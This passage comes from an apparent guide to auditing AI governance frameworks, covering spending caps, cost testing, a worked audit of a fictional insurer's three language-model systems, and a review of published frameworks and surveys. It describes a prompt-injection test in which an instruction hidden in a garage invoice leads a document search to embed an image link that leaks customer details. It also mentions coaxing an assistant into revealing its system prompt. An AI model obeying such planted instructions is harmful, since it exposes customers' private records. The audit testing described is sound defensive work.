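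The usual reply is to set several limits. OWASP recommends "graceful degradation", which means keeping part of a service running under heavy load rather than letting it all fail. If the assistant normally costs £100 a day, the retailer might send an alert at £150. At £200, the software could switch to a cheaper model and stop answering visitors who haven't signed in. At £300, the assistant would close and show customers a telephone number. Quotas for each user stop most junk requests because an attacker with one account can use up only that account's allowance, but an attacker with thousands of accounts could still reach the overall limit.

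Someone also needs the authority to raise the limit. Uber lets employees exceed their caps with permission in certain cases, according to a TechCrunch report that TrackinDaKraken reposted. At the retailer, the head of customer service, or a deputy at weekends, could be allowed to double the day's cap once. The cap would return to £300 automatically at midnight, because temporary increases otherwise tend to become permanent.

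The retailer should test the cheaper replacement model as thoroughly as the normal one. Otherwise, an attacker could deliberately run up costs to trigger a switch to a weaker model.

For services that really must not stop, the retailer could replace the hard cap with a high emergency limit and a person on duty who has to respond within, say, fifteen minutes. Spending can then exceed the budget, but only by what is spent during those fifteen minutes and any delay in the usage data.

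### Testing a cap

The auditor can test a spending cap cheaply by triggering it. The engineers create a test account with the same settings as the live one but a cap of $20, and a script sends harmless requests until the provider or the retailer's own software refuses one. The people who receive the alerts should not know when the test will run. The auditor records when spending passed $20, when the alert arrived, when a person first responded, when the first request was refused, and how much the provider eventually charged.

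The finding should give the delay before the cap took effect as well as the amount of the overshoot. Suppose the script spends $0.30 a minute against a $20 cap and the first refusal comes at $23.30. The overshoot is only $3.30, but the cap took effect eleven minutes late. With the same delay, a group of live agents spending $50 a minute would overshoot by $550.

A second test covers loops. The auditor gives an agent in the test account a task that it can't finish, such as tracking a parcel through a service that always returns an error, and counts the steps until something stops it. If the agent starts other agents, their steps count too. The auditor also watches what the software does after a refusal. Some programs treat any refusal as a temporary fault and keep retrying, and may switch to a second provider where nobody has set a cap.

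Last, the auditor compares the live account's configuration with the test account's to check that the settings match, and reads the live account's history for the period to find any days when someone raised or removed the cap. Repeating the first test on a Saturday night will probably be a better test of the alerts than repeating it on a Tuesday morning.

### Usage data as audit evidence

Bills can help an auditor assess more than cost. In *How AI costs and usage can strengthen AI governance*, EY partners Jennings and McLain (2026) argue that cost and usage data can strengthen oversight, accountability and investment decisions.

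At the retailer, the most direct use of the provider's invoice is to check the inventory of AI systems. Every key and account on the invoice should match an inventory entry, and a charge with no entry points to an unregistered system. A system listed as live but with no charges may have moved to another supplier.

Usage data can also show whether a control operated. Suppose a policy requires a second model to check the sources in every reply, using one call per reply. If the assistant sent 60,000 replies in a quarter and the bill shows 41,000 calls to the checker, about a third of the replies went out unchecked. A sudden rise in tokens per conversation could be an early sign of a loop, or of someone probing the assistant with hostile instructions.

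These usage figures measure how much a system ran, not whether its answers were right. They also become less reliable once staff have a reason to change them. If an auditor at Amazon had used token counts to see which teams depended on AI, the counts would have partly reflected how much employees wanted to climb the ranking.

### Whether cost belongs in AI governance

There is a good case for leaving cost to financial control, because finance departments already set budgets, approve exceptions and investigate overspending, and separate rules in the AI framework could contradict theirs. One financial-services respondent to the FinOps survey called AI "simply another bucket of spend" that needs the same discipline as any other technology.

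Other sources treat cost as part of AI governance. IF4IT's *Enterprise AI Governance Best Practices* has a chapter on cost, which recommends that organisations attribute costs to the use cases and agents that incur them. In *AI Economics* (2026), Tatum and Carames, of the accounting firm EisnerAmper, observe that governance programmes often focus on security, compliance and risk, and argue that organisations must also understand what AI costs to operate.

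The second view is stronger for this failure, because finance can't stop a loop. Engineers control the software step limits, caps and quotas that can, and finance may not know they exist. Choosing a cheaper model affects accuracy and security as well as the bill. A stolen key is a security incident that first appears as a charge. Even the specialists mostly work outside finance. In the FinOps survey, 78% of the teams reported to the head of technology and 8% to the chief financial officer.

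An organisation can control runaway costs without a separate AI budget process. Finance can decide how much each system may spend, while the AI framework requires every system to have a working spending cap, a named person who may raise it and a test before launch. Value for money and planned growth can stay in the ordinary budget. If the organisation prefers to keep all of these rules in a finance policy, the AI approval procedure should block the launch of any system that doesn't meet that policy.

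## A worked audit of one organisation's framework

An audit of a whole framework has to deal with all five failures in several systems at once. Suppose an insurer that sells home and motor policies runs three language-model systems:

- System A drafts letters to customers about their claims. The insurer built it on a rented model, and a claims handler edits each letter before sending it.
- System B is a document search that the insurer buys from a vendor. It answers staff questions from policy wordings, claim files, and papers that customers and repair garages send in.
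- System C is a coding agent that writes and tests changes to the insurer's software.

The audit covers January to June. The internal auditors issue their report on 30 September and retest in January.

### Agreeing the scope and criteria

The auditors can draw on guidance from three bodies. COSO describes a cycle in which management sets up governance, lists its uses of AI, assesses the risks, designs and implements controls, monitors them and starts again. The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) bind internal auditors and set out the steps of an audit, but they are not specific to AI. ISACA, an association for IT auditors, publishes the IT Audit Framework (ITAF), whose fifth edition adds guidance on auditing AI. Holders of ISACA's CISA qualification must follow ITAF, according to its *ITAF Updates Reflect Evolving Emerging Technology Landscape*. The insurer's auditors follow the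 IIA's steps, compare the insurer's controls with COSO's, and borrow some test methods from ISACA.

The scope covers the three systems, the five failures and the six months. It also includes the purchasing, security and finance policies, because they may contain controls that the AI policy lacks. Kerr warns in *The Risks of Auditing AI Without a Rulebook* that audit functions often assess the pieces of an AI system in isolation. The auditors therefore follow each system from the data it reads to the decision someone makes with its output.

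A criterion is the standard against which an auditor compares what happens. Under the IIA's rules, auditors must use the criteria set by the board and senior management if these are adequate. If they aren't, the auditors must find better ones in discussion with the board and senior management. The insurer's AI policy requires letters to be "accurate", which is too vague to test. So the auditors and senior management agree that no more than 3% of letters may contain an unsupported statement, and they record this limit before anyone draws a sample.

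Published frameworks can fill other gaps. Gartner suggests combining several, such as NIST's for identifying risks, ISO/IEC 42001 for operational controls and ISACA's guidance for audit method. It also advises auditors to turn these into clear criteria of their own, which matters more than the choice of framework.

The auditors can start their interviews from the checklist in the IIA's Artificial Intelligence Auditing Framework (2024). IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026) describes newer questionnaires for management, risk staff, the audit committee and the board. The auditors can use the answers to decide what to examine.

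### Reconciling the inventory

The insurer's register lists nine AI systems. COSO recommends periodic scans or surveys to find systems missing from a register. A survey relies on people admitting that they use unapproved tools, so the auditors compare the register with three sets of records the insurer already keeps.

| Records | AI systems found | On the register | Not on the register |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
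| Purchasing and expense records | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Network logs | 13 | 7 | 6 |
| Cloud and model providers' bills | 6 | 5 | 1 |

Several systems appear in more than one set. After removing duplicates, the auditors count fifteen systems in use, of which eight (53%) are on the register. The ninth registered system is in none of the sets because its department closed the pilot in February.

The overlap between the purchasing records and the network logs gives a rough estimate of how many systems the auditors missed. Nine systems appear in both. If the two sets were independent, the total would be about 11 × 13 / 9 = 15.9, which suggests that the auditors missed about one. The true number is probably higher, because a tool that the insurer pays for is also more likely to show up in its network logs, while a free tool that someone uses on a personal phone would appear in neither.

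The incomplete register is itself a finding. Six of the seven unregistered systems go to the risk function for assessment. The seventh, which has its own provider account, is a second copy of the coding agent that contractors use. The auditors add it to System C, a change of scope that the head of internal audit has to approve.

### Listing the controls and owners

For each system, the auditors list every control that might stop one of the five failures, with its owner and the record it leaves. They grade a control separately for each failure.

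Kale (2026), in *Addressing Control Gaps in Agentic AI Governance*, mentions three controls that organisations with AI agents are likely to have: human approval for high-impact actions, activity logs and access based on a person's role. System C has all three, but none of them stops an agent from repeating a harmless action all weekend, and someone who plants an instruction can still misuse whatever access the agent has.

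The auditors then fill in a first version of the coverage matrix from documents alone, so no cell can score above level 2. Eight cells reach level 2, four reach level 1 and two stay at 0. The fifteenth cell, bias in System C, does not apply because the agent makes no decisions about people and cannot open the code for pricing or claims decisions. The auditors record this reason, check the agent's permissions to confirm it, and note that the cell must be graded if the permissions change.

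### Testing the controls

Records show that five of the eight specified controls operated throughout the six months. The other three stay at level 2. The vendor kept no logs showing that System B's answers linked to their sources. System C's scanner, which should remove passwords before text goes to the provider, left no record either. System A's spending cap has worked only since May.

Carmichael argues in *Why ITAF 5 Matters* that small samples provide limited assurance when auditors can analyse every transaction quickly. The IIA lets auditors test either the full population or a representative sample. For System C, the full check is clearly better. A script examines all 4,180 code changes made in the period and finds nine that went live without a second programmer's approval. A random sample of 60 would have had about an 88% chance of missing all nine. All nine were emergency fixes that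 a colleague reviewed within a day, so the auditors keep this control at level 3 and report the exceptions.

A person has to check claims letters, so the auditors compare a random sample of 300 letters from System A with the claim files. They find unsupported statements in two. The 95% confidence interval for the share of letters with such statements is 0.2% to 2.4%, which is below the agreed limit of 3%, so the control reaches level 4.

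For System B, the insurer relied on its vendor's certificates. *Certified Compliant, Demonstrably Vulnerable* (Singh, 2026) describes a similar scenario in which an assistant with all the necessary certificates passes its security review, but weeks later an employee gets it to reveal its entire system prompt in casual conversation. System B has no injection control to test, so the auditors test how exposed it is. With the vendor's permission, they hide an instruction in a garage's invoice, add the invoice to a copy of the system that contains only invented customers, and ask the copy 50 ordinary questions.

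The IIA expects audit records to be complete enough for another competent auditor to repeat the work and reach the same result. Because a language model's answers vary, the auditors save every question, answer, retrieved passage and setting, along with the date and model version. A colleague can then mark the saved answers again, even if nobody can reproduce them.

### The completed matrix

| Failure | A: claims letters | B: document search | C: coding agent | Weakest |
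|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Hallucination | 4: sample of letters passed | 2: source links, no logs | 3: code review operated | 2 |
| Bias | 3: quarterly comparison of customer groups operated | 1: clause only | Not applicable | 1 |
| Data leakage | 3: access limited to the open claim | 3: permission check operated | 2: password scanner, no logs | 2 |
| Prompt injection | 1: clause only | 0: nothing | 1: clause only | 0 |
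| Runaway cost | 2: cap working only since May | 1: clause only | 0: nothing | 0 |

The insurer's standard for systems built in-house mentions prompt injection but contains no workable control for it. Its purchasing standard, which applies to System B, doesn't mention the attack. The purchasing standard includes a request for departments to watch usage charges, while the in-house standard doesn't cover costs. The finance policy has a general rule against exceeding budgets, but no control that would stop a usage-based bill from going over budget.

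In its draft summary for the board, management states that the framework addresses 86% of the AI risks reviewed. This is correct if level 1 counts as addressing a risk, since 12 of the 14 cells are at level 1 or above. But one new sentence in each standard would raise the figure to 100% without adding any controls. The auditors have shown that a control operates in only 5 of the 14 cells (36%), and in none of the six cells for prompt injection and runaway costs.

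An average would be no better, because the levels are ranks, and moving from 0 to 1 may take one sentence while moving from 3 to 4 takes weeks of testing. The average for hallucination is 3.0, which suggests that controls operate everywhere, although nobody has shown that System B's do. A well-tested letter assistant does nothing to protect the document search, and an attacker can choose which one to attack. The report to the board should therefore give the weakest cell for each failure and name the system.

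### Weighting the cells by possible harm

Judging by the weakest cell can overstate a problem if that cell belongs to a system that could do little damage. The auditors therefore ask management to estimate the largest plausible loss in each cell, and they challenge figures that look too low. If a hidden instruction leads to a data leak, the loss counts only under prompt injection. The estimates below are in thousands of pounds.

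| Failure | A | B | C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hallucination | 400 | 100 | 200 |
| Bias | 300 | 50 | – |
| Data leakage | 300 | 600 | 500 |
| Prompt injection | 300 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Runaway cost | 50 | 50 | 250 |

The total is £8.1 million, and the five cells at level 3 or above account for £1.8 million of it, or 22%. The framework looks worse by this measure than by the 36% figure, because the insurer's best controls are where the possible losses are fairly small. Injection accounts for 65% of the total.

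These figures are weights and do not predict losses, since they leave out how likely each failure is. They are also guesses, so the auditors check whether the conclusion depends on them. If the two largest estimates are double what they should be, the covered share rises to 32%, but injection still accounts for half of the total.

### Rating the findings

The IIA's *Communicating Results of Internal Audit Services*, a 2025 guide, recommends defining the ratings in advance so that two auditors would give the same problem the same rating. Under the insurer's audit manual, a finding is high if the possible loss is at least £1 million, or at least £100,000 when the failure has already happened. Other findings with a possible loss of at least £100,000 are medium, and the rest are low.

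The nine cells below level 3 produce three findings at each rating. The high-rated findings are prompt injection in Systems B and C and runaway costs in System C. According to the IIA's guide, one high finding may outweigh several low ones, and calling an activity satisfactory overall after finding significant problems would be inconsistent. The auditors therefore conclude that the framework is unsatisfactory. Because the IIA requires auditors to acknowledge effective processes, they also report that the controls on claims letters work well against hallucination.

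The first model finding concerns prompt injection in the document search.

| Part | Finding 1: high |
|---|---|
| Criterion | The board's risk statement does not allow any outsider to obtain customer records through a company system. |
| Condition | The framework contains no control against hidden instructions in System B. In 4 of 50 test questions, an instruction in a garage's invoice made the search add an image to its answer. The image's web address contained an invented customer's name and claim number, and the browser sent both to the auditors' server when it loaded the image. |
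| Cause | Purchasing staff check vendors' certificates, and the security team tests only systems built in-house. Nobody is responsible for security-testing an AI product that the insurer buys. |
| Consequence | Anyone who can send the insurer a document could obtain details from claim files, including medical reports. Management estimates the largest plausible loss at £2 million. |
| Recommendation | The head of information security should have the vendor block outside images and links in answers by 14 October. The head of purchasing should require an injection test before the insurer buys any AI product, starting on 30 October. |

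The second concerns the cost of the coding agent.

| Part | Finding 2: high |
|---|---|
| Criterion | The finance policy forbids spending above an approved budget without the finance director's consent. The agent's budget is £12,000 a month. |
| Condition | System C has no spending cap or step limit. Over one weekend in June, an agent repeated a failing test for 41 hours and spent £9,400 before a programmer stopped it. The June bill was £21,100, and the finance director had not approved the excess. |
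| Cause | The agent had a fixed subscription when the insurer approved it. The supplier switched to usage pricing in March, but the approval procedure does not require a new review when pricing changes. |
| Consequence | At about £229 an hour, one agent could spend £20,000 over an 88-hour bank holiday weekend. The engineers can run twelve at once, which would cost about £242,000. |
| Recommendation | The head of engineering should set a monthly cap and a limit for each task by 14 October, name the person who may raise them, and test both. The finance director should require a new approval whenever a supplier changes how it charges, starting on 30 October. |

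In both findings, the cause goes deeper than "there was no control", which would only repeat the condition. The IIA suggests asking why repeatedly until a deeper reason appears. Blocking images fixes System B, but the next product may have the same weakness unless someone becomes responsible for testing purchased AI.

The IIA's form for a finding also includes its significance. ISACA gives more attention to business goals. In one example, ISACA's *Enhancing the IT Audit Report Using COBIT 2019* links missing disaster recovery plans to numbered goals, such as business continuity, from COBIT, ISACA's framework for governing IT. The insurer's board will probably find the loss in pounds easier to use than these goals.

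### Agreeing remedies and retesting

The final report has to name the people responsible for each remedy and give the planned dates. The IIA's guide recommends shorter deadlines for significant findings, and the insurer allows 30 days for findings rated high, 90 for medium and 180 for low.

Managers in the department that uses System B argue that the prompt injection finding is exaggerated because no real attack has occurred. Under the IIA's rules, the auditors must discuss the disagreement, but they don't have to change the finding unless there is a valid reason. The report can set out both positions.

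In January, the auditors retest both findings. The vendor's configuration history shows that System B has blocked outside images and links since 12 October. The auditors repeat the attack with 300 questions and some new wordings. The model adds an image or link to 21 answers, and the software removes all of them. Since only those 21 answers tested the block, the auditors also send 500 images and links in various formats directly to it, and none gets through. The cell's score rises from 0 to 4, with a note that a planted document can still make the search give a false answer.

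System C's new cap also works when the auditors trigger it. But the history shows that an engineer removed it for six days in December without approval, so the cell's score rises only to 2 and the finding stays open. The IIA requires auditors to obtain an explanation when management misses a deadline. The head of internal audit then has to decide whether management has in effect accepted more risk than the insurer tolerates, and take the matter to the board if senior management doesn't resolve it.

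System A's hallucination result, the best in the matrix, drops from 4 to 3 because the provider replaced the model in November. It stays at 3 until someone reads a new sample of letters. System B's prompt injection result would still hold if its model were replaced, because it depends on ordinary software. The contract should require the provider to tell the insurer when it changes a model, since the insurer may not otherwise know when to retest.

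### Skills the audit team lacks

In a 2025 ISACA poll, 70% of audit and assurance professionals believed they would need more AI skills within a year to advance in or even keep their jobs. Training can provide some of these skills. *AAIA (Advanced in AI Audit)* (Geelen, 2026) describes an ISACA certificate for people who already hold an auditing or accounting qualification. The certificate covers AI governance and risk, AI operations, and auditing tools and techniques.

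Most of the work at the insurer needs only ordinary audit skills, such as comparing a register with invoices, reading a configuration history or checking letters against claim files. The injection test needs an experienced tester, because an inexperienced one finding nothing is weak evidence that the system is safe. The IIA allows auditors to take on only work for which they have or can obtain the skills, and suggests considering an outside provider for the rest. The insurer hires a security tester for six days. The tester should not come from the vendor or from a firm that sells the insurer its filters. If the auditors have to borrow someone from the insurer's own security team, they should choose the test cases themselves and watch the tests.

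In an older white paper, *Auditing Artificial Intelligence*, ISACA told auditors they need not audit algorithms and should focus on governance and on how systems fit together. In an article ISACA published in July 2026, Singh calls for a shift from reviewing policies to stress-testing behaviour. The two can be reconciled, since the insurer's auditors tested System B's behaviour without knowing how its algorithm works.

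### Systems run by vendors

The insurer could test System B only because its vendor agreed. Another vendor might refuse both testing and access to the logs. The IIA and ISACA handle such refusals differently.

The IIA treats the refusal as a scope limitation. The auditors discuss it with management, take it to the board if they can't resolve it, and explain it in the report. They still have to reach a conclusion about the controls, and if they can't, they must disclose that the audit did not fully follow the Standards. ISACA's *The Components of the IT Audit Report* provides for a disclaimer of opinion when an auditor cannot obtain enough evidence. For a single system that the auditors couldn't examine, a disclaimer seems more honest than "unsatisfactory", which would imply that they had found something wrong.

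If a vendor refuses testing, the auditors should grade the affected cell in the matrix on the evidence they have and mark it "vendor refused testing". Leaving the cell out would improve the percentages and reward the vendor for refusing. The auditors should recommend that whoever negotiates the contract ask for the right to test and for logs at the next renewal.

### Independence from the people who wrote the framework

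The insurer's risk function helped write the framework and offered to carry out the audit. Its staff know the systems well, so their review would be useful to management. But they would be judging their own choices, including the decision to accept vendors' certificates in place of security tests. The board should treat this review as a self-assessment, and internal audit should repeat the most important tests.

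Internal auditors can have the same conflict. One member of the team moved from the risk function eight months ago, after drafting the standard for in-house systems. The IIA presumes that auditors lack objectivity about any activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months, so the former risk officer can explain to colleagues how the standard came about but should not grade it. COSO also asks organisations to separate the people who configure an AI system from those who approve or review its output. The insurer needs both safeguards, because an independent auditor doesn't help much if the engineer who sets a spending cap can also approve its removal.

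Advising on a framework can impair internal audit's objectivity when it later audits that framework. Gartner recommends that heads of internal audit join AI governance committees where feasible, so that they hear about new systems early. At the insurer, the head of internal audit attends the committee and commented on a draft of the framework. The IIA permits such advice, but the head of internal audit must confirm that it doesn't impair objectivity before the team audits the result. Voting to approve a system would go beyond advice, because approval is a management decision. If the head of internal audit were responsible for part of the AI programme, someone outside the audit function would have to oversee the audit of that part.

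## Whether security and cost are in fact missing

The imaginary insurer scored worst on prompt injection and runaway costs. Critics often complain that real AI governance frameworks have the same two gaps, covering hallucination, bias and data leakage but leaving out security and cost.

A framework's text can show coverage only up to level 2. Only a survey or, better, an audit can show whether anyone operates the controls.

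### What the published frameworks contain

In the table, "specified" means the document describes an action against the failure. "Named" means it mentions the failure, or something that plainly includes it, but describes no such action. "Absent" means it contains at most a general clause.

| Failure | NIST Generative AI Profile | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | OWASP Top 10, 2025 edition |
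|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Specified: section 2.2; action MS-2.5-003, check sources and citations | Absent: A.6.2.4 requires testing in general | Named: Article 15 requires suitable accuracy | Specified: LLM09 |
| Bias | Specified: section 2.6; action MS-2.11-002, compare groups | Named: C.2.5, fairness | Specified: Article 10(2)(f) and (g), look for bias in the data and reduce it | Absent |
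| Data leakage | Specified: section 2.4; action MS-2.10-001, try to extract private data | Named: C.2.7, privacy | Named: Article 15(5), confidentiality attacks | Specified: LLM02 |
| Prompt injection | Specified: section 2.9; action MS-2.7-007, red-team for it | Absent: C.2.10 covers security in general | Named: Article 15(5), inputs designed to make a model err | Specified: LLM01 |
| Runaway cost | Absent | Absent: A.4.5 requires a record of computing resources | Absent | Specified: LLM10 |

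NIST's profile covers prompt injection about as fully as bias, so a company that copied it would have a written security test. A company that worked only from the main NIST framework of January 2023 might not have one, because that framework lists data poisoning and stolen models among its security concerns but not prompt injection. If a policy is described as "aligned with NIST", the auditor should ask whether that includes the profile.

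The EU AI Act is harder to grade. Its phrase about inputs that cause a model to make mistakes refers to adversarial examples, such as an altered image that a model misreads. A command hidden in a product review arguably fits too, but a vendor could read the clause without thinking of it. Articles 10 and 15 also bind the provider of a high-risk system, such as the company that sells the retailer its recruitment software.

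ISO/IEC 42001 contains little about any of the five failures, because it leaves an organisation to assess its own risks and choose its own controls. This is a weakness for an auditor looking for specific controls, but it applies to hallucination as much as to security.

COSO's 2026 guidance is not in the table because its principles don't fit neatly under individual failures. Its advice on ownership, documentation and changes could support a control against any of the five.

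Only OWASP's list specifies controls on runaway costs, such as rate limits and quotas, and the 2026 edition keeps that entry. On cost, NIST's profile goes no further than mentioning "sponge examples", inputs designed to waste computing power, in the same action that covers prompt injection. That might lead a tester to simulate an outsider's attempt to run up the bill, but it wouldn't reveal an agent stuck in a loop. A company can meet the ISO control on computing resources by recording that it rents a model, without limiting what it spends on it.

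OWASP's list, by contrast, has no entry for bias, so a security team that based its whole framework on it would cover cost but miss discrimination. What a framework misses depends a good deal on which document the organisation started from.

### A count of 684 American federal documents

A handful of well-known texts may not be typical. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines how 684 US federal documents cover 24 AI risks. The documents come from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies kept by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They include bills that never passed as well as laws, executive orders and agency guidance. Their last major activity was between January 2020 and 20 January 2026.

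Each document received one of three scores for each risk:

- 1 if it did not mention the risk.
- 2 if it mentioned the risk briefly, in no more than a few sentences and without specific measures.
- 3 if it described measures with clear procedures, which typically took a paragraph or more.

A document scored 2 or 3 only if it addressed the risk itself. For example, describing a committee that oversees AI did not count as covering the risk that oversight fails. A score of 2 is close to coverage level 1 on this reference's scale, and a score of 3 is closer to level 2, although a document can score 3 without naming an owner.

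The study's categories don't match the five failures exactly. The closest ones are:

| Failure | Closest category | Mention it | Treat it in detail | Share in detail |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hallucination | False or misleading information | 91 | 25 | 27.5% |
| Bias | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 37 | 42.5% |
| Bias | Unequal performance across groups | 84 | 32 | 38.1% |
| Data leakage | Compromise of privacy | 184 | 48 | 26.1% |
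| Prompt injection | AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | 332 | 73 | 22.0% |
| Runaway cost | None | – | – | – |

American policymakers have not overlooked AI security. It is the most frequently mentioned of the 24 risks, appearing in almost half of the documents. About twice as many documents cover it in detail as cover unfair discrimination in detail.

In the last column, only 22% of the documents that mention security go into detail. This low share is better evidence that people mention security casually than that they neglect it, because it falls whenever someone adds a passing reference to security to a document about something else. If about 160 of the 259 brief mentions disappeared, the share would rise to the 42.5% for discrimination without any improvement in security. Privacy and false information also have shares below 28%, so discrimination is the exception.

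Some of the brief mentions are weak. Hung and colleagues describe documents that ask for a roadmap on security vulnerabilities without setting criteria for judging them. Others call for several departments to coordinate on security but assign no responsibilities.

The security category is also much broader than prompt injection. It includes faults in hardware and in AI development tools, so a detailed document about protecting chips would count among the 73. The study doesn't count prompt injection separately, and the number of documents that cover it in detail could be far lower.

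#### Whether the scores can be trusted

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored the documents. The researchers chose it because it performed best when they compared several models with human experts on six documents, a small sample for a test of 24 risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the mapping project, describes its findings as indicative and uses spot checks to find misclassifications while a systematic validation study continues.

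The comparison between security and discrimination depends on the distinction between a brief mention and a detailed treatment, which is probably the hardest one for a model to draw. Still, some of the gap is likely to be real, because the errors would have to be large to explain all of it. For security to reach 42.5%, 68 of the 259 brief mentions, or about a quarter, would have to be detailed treatments that the model misclassified, with no such errors on discrimination.

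Hung and colleagues also acknowledge that they count a narrow bill the same as a major executive order, leave out state and local rules, and score documents on detail, which may not produce effective controls. AGORA also leaves out most general laws that apply to AI but don't mention it. For example, experts rated finance and insurance extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, yet only 93 of the documents mention the sector. Most of the rules for banks and insurers come from laws that are not about AI, so the low count does not mean the sector is unregulated.

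These are also government documents, and 415 of the 684 mention national security. It would be odd if they ignored attacks on AI systems. A retailer writing an AI policy has different concerns, so the study can't show how often company frameworks omit security.

#### What the missing cost category means

None of the 24 categories covers an organisation's overspending on its own AI use. The environmental harm category includes the energy that data centres consume, but as a harm to other people, not an expense for the organisation. Thirty-eight documents mention this category, two of them in detail.

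The researchers' list of risks has no cost category, so the study would have had nowhere to record a federal budget rule for AI, even if one were among the 684 documents. The documents may therefore address spending without the study showing it. An organisation that builds its framework from such a list will have no heading for a spending cap.

### What security chiefs report

IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) reports a survey of 113 chief information security officers, conducted with the recruitment firm Artico Search. IANS sells research and advice to security teams, so it benefits if those teams think they are behind.

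| What the organisation has | Share |
|---|---:|
| A separate AI policy | 66% |
| Alignment with the NIST framework | 61% |
| A formal register of approved AI tools | 60% |
| Prompt logging and monitoring | 31% |
| Rules that flag AI-related data leaving the company | 28% |
| Regular audits of the AI inventory | 23% |
| Detection of and defences against prompt injection | 19% |
| AI-specific red teaming | 16% |
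| Output filters or similar guardrails | 15% |

At least 42% of the sample follow NIST but have no defences against prompt injection, even if every organisation with such defences also follows NIST. That is more than two thirds of the organisations that follow NIST. NIST's profile includes testing for prompt injection, so these organisations lack defences against a risk that their framework already covers.

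About 71% of the companies had never done adversarial testing of their AI systems, and 37% did not currently consider it a priority. Some companies may have tested once and stopped, since 29% have tested at some point but only 16% list red teaming among their controls. Adrian Sanabria, an IANS faculty member, suggests automating these tests and running them at every deployment, as programmers do for ordinary code.

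Many of the untested systems are exposed. In the survey, 74% of companies' AI environments drew data from outside sources through APIs, plug-ins or similar connections. If the percentages have the same base, at least 55% use outside data and have no injection defences.

But the survey doesn't show that security is less well covered than the other failures. Output filters, which can catch leaked data and offensive or unsupported answers, are slightly rarer than injection defences (15% against 19%), but with 113 respondents that difference is only four or five people. IANS's published figures also include nothing on bias tests, error rates or spending caps, and security chiefs may not be the right people to ask about those.

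Comparing the EY and IANS surveys could overstate how much better companies control cost than prompt injection, because the surveys put different kinds of question to different people. EY asked senior American business leaders about a fairly vague arrangement, and 64% said that their organisation monitored AI usage and had clear budget limits. A budget limit may be only a figure in a spreadsheet. IANS's 19% comes from asking specialists about a particular technical defence. If IANS had asked whether companies "manage the risk of attacks on AI", far more than 19% would probably have agreed.

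A fair comparison would require asking the same organisations equally specific questions about all five failures, such as whether anyone had planted a hostile instruction or triggered a spending cap in the past year. An organisation's internal auditors could start by putting these questions to its own departments.

### New South Wales

Auditors can check the kinds of claims that survey respondents make without proof. The Audit Office of NSW's *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026) examines 26 of the Australian state's largest agencies. Its AI chapter covers ten of them, chosen mainly because they use AI the most or could benefit most from it.

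All ten had made someone accountable for AI. Eight had considered AI in their training and seven reported on it regularly to senior management, but only five had reviewed their risk management for AI and only one had considered it in procurement. Half had their own AI policy. All ten kept registers, but four listed only systems that had gone through the state's AI assessment, so any project that had not been assessed would be missing.

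The auditors also selected 15 AI projects. Four had no cyber risk assessment. Two had not been through the state's AI assessment, which builds on principles of community benefit, fairness, privacy and security, accountability and transparency. The framework did not exist when those two systems went live, but agencies are supposed to apply it to existing systems too.

On these figures, agencies skipped the cyber risk assessment twice as often as the broader assessment. That fits the complaint, but the difference is only two projects out of 15, and the broader assessment has its own security principle. The figures also don't show that the other 11 projects could resist prompt injection, because a cyber risk assessment may cover only passwords, backups and encryption.

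Ordinary security was also weak. Only 33% of the 71 bodies that report to the state's cyber security agency met all the mandatory requirements for protecting their systems, and another 22% left this to a third party. Patching and data security were among the weakest areas. An agency that doesn't patch its servers on time is unlikely to have excellent controls on its chatbot, and the gaps in those controls may have little to do with its AI framework.

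One case study in the report describes a project that the auditors consider well controlled. The state uses AI to find drivers without seatbelts in roadside photographs, and at least three people review each potential offence before anyone is penalised. Software deletes images that show no offence and crops or blurs the rest. These measures appear under the heading "Privacy and security", but nearly all of them protect privacy. The case study has no section on fairness, although fairness is one of the state's principles. It therefore covers bias less than data leakage, and barely covers attacks on the system. However, the system is a photo classifier rather than a language model, so it has no instructions for a stranger to override.

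#### The finding on cost

Most of the ten agencies did not track the cost of their AI centrally or set budgets for it. The auditors warned that the shift to per-token pricing could bring unexpected costs. This is a rare case of a public auditor treating usage-based AI spending as a governance problem.

The auditors found that most agencies could not see their total AI spending centrally. They did not report any overruns or establish whether anything would have stopped runaway costs. A project team might have had its own budget and a working cap without head office knowing.

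The report's only recommendation on AI is that agencies apply the state's assessment framework to all the systems that require it, throughout each system's life. None of the framework's five principles mentions spending, so an agency could carry out the recommendation in full and still not know what its AI costs, unless its finance team acts on the auditors' warning.

The state replaced its AI ethics policy with a new operational policy in July 2026, after the period the auditors examined. Its Office of AI expects the new policy to help with some of the issues the auditors raised.

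### The Australian tax office and other federal bodies

The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) audits federal bodies on behalf of Parliament. By 30 June 2024, 56 of them had told the ANAO that they used AI, up from 27 a year earlier. Of these, 36 had an internal policy on using AI and 15 had one on assurance, meaning how to check that use.

The share with a policy on use rose from 44% to 64% in that year, but the number of bodies using AI without such a policy also rose, from about 15 of 27 to 20. The count doesn't cover what the policies contain, so it is evidence of a general delay in governance but can't support a claim about security or cost in particular.

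ANAO's audit of the Australian Taxation Office (ATO), the national tax authority, is more specific. In May 2024 the ATO was running 43 AI models it had built itself, mainly to identify tax claims that might be wrong. Most of the auditors' findings therefore concern statistical models and bear only indirectly on prompt injection.

The ATO had documented its security controls but could not show that they operated, which is level 2 at best on the five-level scale. It had authorised the platform on which its data scientists build and run models, on the condition that staff confirm that the security controls worked. By June 2024, staff had not finished these checks or planned the remaining ones, although the platform had been running in the cloud since December 2022. The cloud provider sent regular reports on its own controls, but nobody at the ATO reviewed them for two years. The platform's security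 plan still followed a 2019 version of the government's security manual.

Bias was no better covered. The ATO's own rules required data ethics assessments, but 32 of its 43 models (74%) had no completed assessment. Even among the 22 models introduced after January 2022, only ten had one. Work on bias can still happen without a completed assessment. Staff had examined two possible biases in a group of models that check work-related expenses long before they completed the ethics assessment for those models in December 2024. Even so, the ATO did not fit the expectation that bias would be well controlled and security neglected.

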